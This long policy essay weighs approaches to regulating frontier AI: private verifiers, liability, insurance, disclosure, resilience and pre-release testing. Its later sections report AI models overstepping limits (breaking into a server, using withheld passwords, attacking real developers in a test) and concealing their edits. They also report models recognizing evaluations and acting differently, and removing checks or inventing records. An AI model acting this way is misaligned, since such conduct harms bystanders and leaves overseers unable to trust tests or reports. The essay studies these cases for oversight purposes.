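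Giving the board its own power to block models would run into another constitutional limit. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not have the final say. An AI board that blocked releases would likely need a similar review by officials, and after *Slaughter* the president could fire them. A private board also would not stop a president from using other laws. According to TechCentral, Hassabis's plan would leave in place the export controls that shut down two Anthropic models in June.

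Gadinis's proposal therefore looks better suited to writing standards than to enforcing them. It is still useful, because a public standard written by people the president cannot dismiss would make a politically motivated decision easier to spot.

### Capture and the 737 MAX

Hadfield and Clark recognize that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They discuss two cases in which governments relied on private judgments and did too little to check them.

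Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and many securities with top ratings turned out to be very risky. Hadfield and Clark stress that the agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law shielded them from liability for their errors. The FRONTIER Act would add oversight but keep much of the protection from liability. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, because one lawsuit could bankrupt a small testing firm. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk little beyond losing its license.

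The other case is the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had long authorized Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. The MAX had new software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. Boeing later admitted that two employees had misled the FAA's pilot-training officials about this change, and the pilots' manuals did not describe the software. False sensor readings triggered the software before both fatal crashes.

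Congressional investigators found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed several times to protect the agency's interests. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. Hadfield and Clark add that the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes.

The same system of delegation had also approved many safe aircraft, and Boeing's inspectors were its own employees, whereas the AI schemes would use outside firms. But an outside firm would still depend on the developer to tell it what had changed since the last test. The FAA had this problem with Boeing, which knew about the change to the software when the officials who needed to know did not.

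Independent evaluators already depend on developers for computing credits and models, as well as information. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's server, METR investigated with about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A less generous company could have made the investigation much harder, though this is not evidence that METR was lenient toward OpenAI.

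The 2026 schemes contain some protections. California lets the company under assessment pay the verifier but forbids any payment that depends on the result. An auditor on the state's register may not seek a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only the period of the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI company soon afterwards therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

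As a safeguard, FINRA requires more public members than industry members on its board. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. It proposes that only money from outside the industry fund the writing of standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. That would be a stronger safeguard than board seats, provided someone outside the industry was willing to fund the standards.

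Anthropic's suggestion of assigning evaluators at random would address the problem more directly, but it would also remove most of the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark rely on. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for frontier models, since there are too few developers to support much competition anyway.

### Would an inspector report a danger outside the standard?

In the earlier example of a model whose users become emotionally dependent on it, a private inspector hired to check the developer's defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons might come across these users' logs. Reporting the problem would take time, annoy the client and do nothing to help the inspector complete the job.

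Accounting has a system like the one Gadinis proposes, in which an independent board writes the standards and outside firms check the accounts. In 2008, that system did not stop the investment bank Lehman Brothers from hiding how much it had borrowed. Lehman was using a loophole to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of each quarter. A Lehman executive told the bank's auditors at Ernst & Young about this in June, three months before the bank collapsed. The bankruptcy examiner later found that the auditors had not told the board's audit committee. Ernst & Young maintained that Lehman's accounts had followed the accounting rules.

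Gadinis wants auditors to verify that each developer did what the standard requires. The auditors would have to report emotional dependence only if the board had included it in the standard or had added a general duty to report serious harms.

Hassabis's body could add a test for dependence within a few months, faster than Congress could change a law. But it would do most of its work in the 30 days before release, and dependence takes months to appear. Developers would also work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities", a phrase that suggests security flaws more than harm to lonely users. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. The Treasury plan could easily produce such a body, since it was partly an attempt to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks.

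A California verifier could study dependence, because it chooses its own methods. But it would have no duty to tell the state what it found. The annual report that the law requires covers the verifier's methods, funding and governance, but not the results of its assessments.

The FRONTIER Act gives inspectors the strongest reason to report new dangers, such as a new way for a model to escape control, though it covers only catastrophic risks. A verifier has seven days to report new information or an unexpected ability that invalidates an earlier finding. It loses its license if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

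The bill defines catastrophe much more narrowly than its title suggests. The risk must be "foreseeable", and a single incident must pass the same threshold as in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Emotional dependence meets none of these conditions. A bridge collapse that killed 60 people because engineers had relied on a model's bad advice would not qualify either. A verifier that missed a new danger could also excuse itself by saying the danger was not "foreseeable".

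Congress could fix part of this by requiring licensed inspectors to tell the government about any serious harm they find, and by protecting them if the developer objects. Since 1995, a similar European rule has required auditors to report certain serious problems at a bank to its supervisor, even though the bank is their client. The rule followed the collapse of BCCI, a bank that had hidden an enormous fraud. An AI version would need to cover harm to the public as well as lawbreaking and threats to the company's survival.

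Inspectors would also need to see the evidence. The FRONTIER Act entitles a verifier to the records "reasonably necessary" for its assessment, but a developer could argue that conversations with lonely users have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

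## The case for liability, disclosure and resilience instead of approval

Most of the proposals so far would let somebody stop the release of a model. Other critics think the government should not require permission while people understand the risk so poorly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They argue that licensing would therefore restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which a liberal democracy should not do. Hinton starts from much the same ignorance but would make the developer prove that its model is safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would make the government justify the restriction.

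Critics of approval propose three alternatives: liability, under which courts make developers pay for harm; disclosure; and resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Few of them want all three. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants far more liability than American law now imposes. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first and worry that liability could discourage development. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, opposes both expanded liability and compulsory transparency.

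### Courts and unforeseen harms

Thierer and Chilson think the United States mostly has the law it needs. It has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as computers or software, and several agencies can already recall dangerous products or act against deceptive ones. An agency for every use of AI would have to understand fields as different as policing and music, and they say it would become a "shadow legislator". That objection is weaker against the agencies proposed in 2026, which would deal only with frontier models and a few catastrophic risks.

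Tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, covers almost every risky activity by default. If a model empties someone's bank account, the victim can sue even if no statute mentions models or bank accounts. Liability therefore looks well suited to unanticipated risks, because it does not depend on a regulator having listed them.

But courts usually hold a company liable only for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and an "unforeseeable" injury typically doesn't count, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The Privy Council in London, which then heard Australian appeals, decided ten years later that the ship's operator did not have to pay for the burned wharf,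 because it could not reasonably have known that oil floating on water would catch fire. (In a later case about the same fire, on different evidence, the same court reached the opposite result.)

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes closing this gap with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model does even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, as he explains in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*. Negligence law rewards a company for adopting well-established precautions, while strict liability gives it a reason to look for new ones. Even a developer that can't foresee a particular harm can test for longer or release the model to fewer people at first. Weil adds that a regulator has to judge a model before anything has gone wrong, whereas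 a jury can study a particular failure.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the 2024 article, thinks negligence law can do more than Weil believes. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a court can find that releasing a dangerous model was itself negligent. He would also let an injured person reach a jury just by showing that the model malfunctioned badly, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Several families have sued OpenAI over such deaths, and some allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI disputes this and says it tested thoroughly. Lawsuits can make decisions about testing and release public when no regulator has asked about them.

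The emotionally dependent users from the earlier example would have a weaker case. Tort law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and gives only limited protection against emotional harm. Ramakrishnan would extend that protection, but someone who had merely stopped seeing friends would still struggle to show an injury and prove that the model caused it. Causation can be hard to prove for more obvious harms too. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. When a victim does sue, a judgment can take years or even decades, and by then the developer will have replaced the model many times.

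### Harm larger than the company

The economist Steven Shavell described the basic tradeoff in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Regulation falls short because the regulator doesn't know enough about the risk, and liability does because some victims never sue and some companies can't pay. Frontier AI has both problems in an extreme form, since developers know much more than officials do but could cause damage that exceeds what their companies are worth.

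Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to the public is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is

1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million.

It would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that eliminated the danger, even though the precaution would be worth $1 billion to the public.

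Ramakrishnan shows that strict liability can make this worse. For example, a company worth less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, but the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, being careful might persuade a jury not to hold it liable. So although strict liability deals better than negligence with unforeseen harms, it is worse for harms that exceed a company's assets. Ramakrishnan also worries that a company that has already caused more damage than it can pay for may take even bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to cover it.

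Weil's answer is to award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe, even if none happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its operators. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that a system that would do this also had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. It divides that sum among the victims, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Nobody needs to have listed the danger beforehand, because the accident reveals it.

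These punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. American courts are reluctant to award such high multiples, and they normally require malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but that legislatures are more likely to.

The sums also depend on how often a danger produces a warning. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit before a catastrophe, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court could correct this by multiplying the award by ten, to $20 billion, which a company worth $50 billion could just about survive. If only one deployment in a hundred led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $200 billion, more than the company could pay. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his plan would work poorly if developers expected few warnings. He also recognizes,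 in a reply to readers there, that a developer might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much about large ones.

Weil would therefore make developers buy liability insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover the model, or investors to put up the money instead, could not release it. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid". It is a form of approval before release, with an insurer in place of the FDA. An insurer has an advantage over the private inspectors discussed earlier because, if it has promised to pay for any catastrophe, it loses money when a danger it failed to look for causes one.

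It is doubtful that insurers could judge the danger. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point to insurance against cyberattacks. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and they based premiums mostly on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, saying their worries helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be right, since an insurer can require a known precaution even if it cannot tell how risky a customer is.

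Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a narrower scheme in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* A single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover a few large developers against catastrophes only. Trout argues that insurers can do the most good with catastrophes, because market pressure already makes companies careful about smaller accidents that hurt their customers. The members of a mutual would also have reason to watch one another. But payouts would still be limited to what the mutual and its members have, though that limit would be higher than a single developer's.

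### Disclosure, and the temptation not to look

Schwarcz and Wolff would start with incident reporting, as California did in SB 53. They argue that if companies had reported cyberattacks over the past twenty years, insurers and governments would now know much more about which defenses work. Narayanan and Kapoor also want developers to report incidents, and they want legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They complain that the AI Incident Database contains only incidents covered by journalists, and that there is little research on how criminals use AI.

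Disclosure costs little compared with a drug trial, and it can help courts decide liability cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force, because judges consult them when deciding what a reasonable company would have done. If developers had to publish their practices, careless developers would be easier to spot.

Thierer and Chilson object that nutrition labels barely change what shoppers buy, and that AI companies update their systems so often that many audits would be out of date by the time they were finished. The comparison with labels is poor because incident reports are meant for regulators, insurers and researchers, not shoppers. Their point about speed is a better argument against long audits than against short incident reports.

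Liability can also discourage the investigation that disclosure depends on. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, which a victim's lawyer can use to seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan calls this disincentive "perverse", since much of what we know about frontier risks comes from developers. Strict liability would not remove it, because proof of bad conduct would still increase the damages. He suggests that legislatures could add damages when a company failed to look for a harm or to hire independent investigators, and could even make directors personally liable after a catastrophe.

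He doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, that developers needed a legal duty to investigate risks, and that independent parties needed the power to check. His change of mind shows how much the case for relying on the courts depends on how dangerous frontier models are, though it does not settle the question.

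### Defenses that don't depend on the source

Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the effort into protecting what an attacker or a faulty model might damage. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defenses would work even if a developer's safeguards failed or a thief stole the model.

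*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues from the example of software that finds security flaws automatically. Such software has outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download it. Governments did not ban it, and defenders used it to repair their own systems. The paper argues that restrictions on AI models would cause a delay of a few months at most, because competitors and freely downloadable models catch up. It accepts that a short delay could help defenders prepare.

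The break-in at Hugging Face supports this approach in one respect. Better security there might have stopped the agents, whether or not anyone had predicted that a developer's own test would produce an attack. But the case also weakens another part of their argument. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, partly because a system would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did their damage even though nobody had trusted them with access to Hugging Face's server.

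Resilience is better at handling unexpected causes than unexpected harms. An email filter does nothing for users who depend emotionally on a chatbot. Good mental health services would help them whatever the cause of their distress, but the public would pay for a problem that the developer created. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, while Weil thinks the basic problem is that developers do not pay for the harm they cause.

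Some of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose are also risky. Wide access to powerful models would help defenders and limit the power of a few companies, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far. Building it requires money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company.

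### The costs of a veto

These critics would object even to an approval agency that understood the risks well. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts AI models, which often last 10 to 15 months, with drugs, which take 10 to 15 years to develop. The comparison is misleading because the figure for drugs includes years of laboratory work and trials. The FDA's own review usually takes six to ten months, but even a review of that length would use up much of a model's useful life. The delay would also keep hospitals and security teams from using the model to find flaws before attackers did. Economists have tried to weigh this loss formally against the benefits of waiting.

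Castro adds that American companies would bear these costs while anyone could download models released abroad. Large companies could bear the costs more easily. Thierer and Chilson expect a regulator for a single industry to be especially prone to capture, because neither the agency nor the leading companies want newcomers to disrupt them. The thresholds in the 2026 proposals partly address this objection by exempting smaller companies, but they would not help a challenger that had just outgrown the exemption.

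The political objection, that officials could abuse the power to withhold approval, is harder to answer. Castro says a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up every commercial release of the company's frontier models. Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, warns that officials would be especially tempted to retaliate against a product that people use to express themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

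Yet the United States had no approval agency in June 2026, when the administration used export controls against Anthropic. According to Londoño, officials justified the decision with verbal evidence and produced no expert report. Londoño therefore wants Congress to pass a law that limits the government to addressing significant risks and puts its power under clear constitutional checks. Londoño dislikes the idea of a formal vetting system set up by Congress, but even that system would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. A president could still pressure the officials who ran it, but a company that disagreed could challenge a written decision.

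## Can testing before release find harms nobody has named?

All of these positions depend partly on a guess about how much testing can reveal before a product's release. If tests often expose dangers that nobody had listed, an approval agency can act on them before release, when its power is greatest. If such dangers mostly appear in use, the power to refuse a release matters less, and monitoring and the power to suspend matter more. Drugs are the best first example, because companies test them more thoroughly than almost any other product and researchers have tracked what happened after release.

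### What drug trials miss

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) tracked all 222 new therapies that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications (alerts to doctors and patients) until February 2017. Seventy-one of the therapies, or 32%, had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and only three were withdrawals.

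According to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing took the result as a sign that the FDA keeps looking for risks after approval, but also that many patients take a drug before its risks become clear.

The 32% doesn't measure only unanticipated risks, because a new boxed warning can concern a harm that the FDA knew about but underestimated, and the study's categories don't separate the two. The study also leaves out every drug that a company abandoned because a trial exposed a danger. The fact that there were only three withdrawals suggests that the FDA's overall judgment usually held up and that the advice on using the drug changed instead. But withdrawals are a poor measure of harm, since OxyContin is still on sale.

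Other studies also found safety problems after approval. Lexchin's *How safe are new drugs?* (2014) found that roughly 4% of the drugs approved in Canada from 1990 through 2009 were later withdrawn for safety reasons. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) approved by a faster route from 2011 to 2020 had some later safety action. That study also counted ordinary new warnings, so its 69% is not comparable with Downing's 32%. Withdrawal can also come long after the first report of an adverse reaction. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which covers withdrawals worldwide, found that for drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first such report and ten years to the first withdrawal.

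Trials miss harms mainly because they are small and short. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose that 1% of the people who might take a drug would have a heart attack in a given year anyway, and the drug doubles that rate. In a six-month trial with 500 people on the drug and 500 on a placebo, the expected numbers of heart attacks are

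500 × 2% × ½ = 5 with the drug, and 500 × 1% × ½ = 2.5 without it.

A statistical test could not distinguish that difference from chance. If a million people then took the drug for a year, it would cause about 10,000 extra heart attacks.

Longer review doesn't obviously help. Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had later safety events at about half the rate of other drugs, perhaps because easy decisions are quicker. Drugs approved close to a regulatory deadline had nearly twice the rate of others, which fits the pressure that FDA officials described in the Ranbaxy case.

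### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, and the trial that first exposed the problem was designed to study something else. Merck developed Vioxx to avoid the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999. By then, about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Some researchers already had theoretical reasons to fear that this type of drug might promote blood clots, though.

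Merck ran a larger trial, called VIGOR, to prove the benefit to the stomach. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems compared with naproxen, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial couldn't show whether this was true, because nobody in it took a placebo.

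The FDA had these results in 2000, but the heart risk was not added to the label until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial to test whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the colon. In that trial, 46 patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event over three years, compared with 26 taking a placebo. By the time Merck withdrew the drug, it had been on sale for more than five years, and about 20 million Americans had taken it.

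Both trials exposed the heart risk because the investigators recorded every serious illness and had a comparison group, even though Merck ran neither trial to study the heart. But both sets of results came after approval. If the FDA had required VIGOR's results before approving the drug, it would have had the warning in time, along with Merck's explanation for it.

Vioxx caused a public outcry and calls for better ways to detect side effects, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require new studies of a drug already on sale and to order changes to its safety warnings, which the agency previously had to negotiate. The same law required the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health care data, and the agency began work on this system, called Sentinel, in 2008. Congress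 in effect conceded that trials before approval would continue to miss some harms. The FDA has since come to rely more on evidence that companies gather after approval, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes.

### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the chatbot began telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

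The update had passed OpenAI's tests. It did well on fixed sets of questions, including those about behavior. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI's published principles discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the danger for some time, but none of the tests that could have stopped the release measured it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the new version said that it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the good quantitative results and released it.

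OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked like an improvement but together made the model too agreeable. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement.

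The small trial with users had the same weakness, because OpenAI mainly recorded whether they liked the update and how much they used it. Researchers running a drug trial record every illness participants have, and without a similar record, a chatbot developer can count a harm as a success.

OpenAI withdrew the update in less than a week, while Merck took more than five years to withdraw Vioxx. That speed is an advantage of software, but it was possible in large part because users could see the flattery in a single conversation. Emotional dependence takes months to develop, and OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its checks before release.

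An approval agency that worked from a fixed list would have passed the update, if the agency had seen it at all. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so the update might not have counted as a new model. An agency with the discretion Frances Kelsey used over thalidomide could have asked for more evidence, provided that OpenAI told it about the testers' unease. But it would have struggled to defend a refusal in court based on testers' feeling that the product was slightly off.

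OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when its only evidence was testers' impressions. A company can do this more easily than a government, which would have to let the company appeal.

### Dangers that testing did expose

A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, largely because testing before release had shown how good it was at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, without human help, it could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, so they could repair it before other people had similar tools.

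Anthropic's fixed tests were of limited use for Mythos Preview. The model solved all 35 challenges that the company ran from a standard hacking benchmark, in each of ten attempts, so the results could not show how far its ability exceeded the test. Anthropic learned more by testing it on real software. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview could do this reliably, in a simplified version of the browser with some of its defenses removed.

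Outsiders broadly agreed. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete an external test simulating an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more, but it failed a similar simulation of an industrial control system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* called the model a major advance in turning flaws into attacks.

The kind of harm was familiar, since cyberattacks are on nearly everyone's list of AI risks, but the size of the jump was a surprise. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these skills. They came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic decided to restrict the model after seeing what it could do, although it notes that its own policy on catastrophic risks did not require this.

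The same model also showed the limits of testing. Before letting employees use an early version in their daily work, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen sets of checks. The staff found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own, and employees began using it on February 24. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When asked to stop one evaluation job, the model shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In other cases, it searched a computer's memory for passwords that Anthropic had withheld. After finding a way to edit files without permission, it made sure the edits would not appear in the change history.

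Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour review caught none of the most worrying behavior, which surfaced only during monitored use inside the company. The behavior was rare and tended to occur during long sessions on networked computers, and such sessions are hard to imitate in a test. The small group of testers also could not reproduce the variety of work that the whole company would give the model. Drug trials miss side effects for much the same reasons.

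In July 2026, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a danger by exposing real people to it. AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated corporate networks. In 122 runs, it counted 19 actions that nobody had authorized, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, the model mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise. It created fake accounts, submitted malicious code to the developers' project and emailed them to press for its approval. One of the developers rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of a security alert and said that it had found no resulting harm.

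Nobody had designed the exercise to test whether a model would attack bystanders. AISI found out because the models had access to the real internet and enough freedom to do something unexpected, which also made the test dangerous. Without internet access, the test would have been safer, but AISI would have learned less.

### When the model recognizes the test

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Carpenter and Ezell had warned of this problem, which does not arise in drug testing.

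Some invented numbers show how much it could matter. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass a test and that the test catches 80% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. It will then pass 92% of the time, and the chance of danger after a pass is

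0.1 × 0.92 / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9) ≈ 9%.

The pass has told the agency almost nothing.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Much seemed to depend on what a model took the test to be for. Models respected the warning 61% of the time when they identified the purpose correctly, but 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The tests and real cases were only approximately matched, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every testing error makes a model look safer than it is.

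Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating harmful behavior in tests as important evidence, whatever the model says about being in a simulation. When they recreated the July incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An agency that followed their advice would give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

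### What open-ended methods add

Fixed tests are still useful because they let a regulator compare models and check that an old fault has not come back, and they let companies know what to expect. After the flattery update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. But repeated tests cover only known risks and selected settings, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* says of OpenAI's own tests. Finding a new harm takes methods in which the tester doesn't decide beforehand what a failure would look like.

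The simplest method is to let skilled people, or AI systems working for them, probe a model however they like. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for bad behavior. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a model is capable of something, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. If the auditors find nothing, it may only be because they didn't think of the right things to try.

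*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often an unreleased model will fail. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations with an older model, then has the unreleased model write the next reply. Reviewers can then count familiar failures and look for new kinds. Because the conversations are real, the model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, in trials with GPT-5 models the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a given fault would become more or less common. It also revealed a form of cheating that narrower tests had missed.

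The method cannot measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. At a billion messages a day, a fault slightly rarer than that would still occur nearly 5,000 times a day. The method also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Because the model writes only the next reply, the method can't show how months of conversation affect a user.

Researchers can also study a model's internals, the patterns of activity inside it as it works. Of the testing methods, this one has the least in common with drug testing, and it partly solves the problem of models that recognize tests. Anthropic used it to estimate that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioral tests. (AISI's 96% came from a different model and different tests, so the two figures do not show a trend.) Anthropic also ran tests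 with this awareness suppressed. When the early versions hid what they had done, their internals showed activity associated with concealment, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. But the researchers were mostly explaining incidents they had already found by other means. Somebody still has to decide which patterns to look for and work out what they mean.

Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group before everyone else, is the closest equivalent to a drug trial. The most useful surprises about Mythos Preview came when Anthropic released it to its own staff and monitored what it did. Anthropic later released it to outside partners for a different purpose, to give defenders a head start. Just Security points out that this head start is only temporary, since other developers will probably catch up, and that at least one group had already gained unauthorized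 access to the model through a vendor.

The choice of participants limits which harms a staged release can reveal. Software companies using a model to find security flaws will learn a lot about hacking but nothing about whether the model makes people lonely. To detect emotional dependence that affects three in a thousand users after six months, a developer might recruit 3,000 ordinary people and regularly ask them about their sleep, friends and mood. It would expect about nine cases. It would also need a comparison group without the model, since some people stop seeing their friends for other reasons. Even then, nine cases might be too few to show a clear difference between the groups. A regulator could require such a trial.

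### What the evidence means for each position

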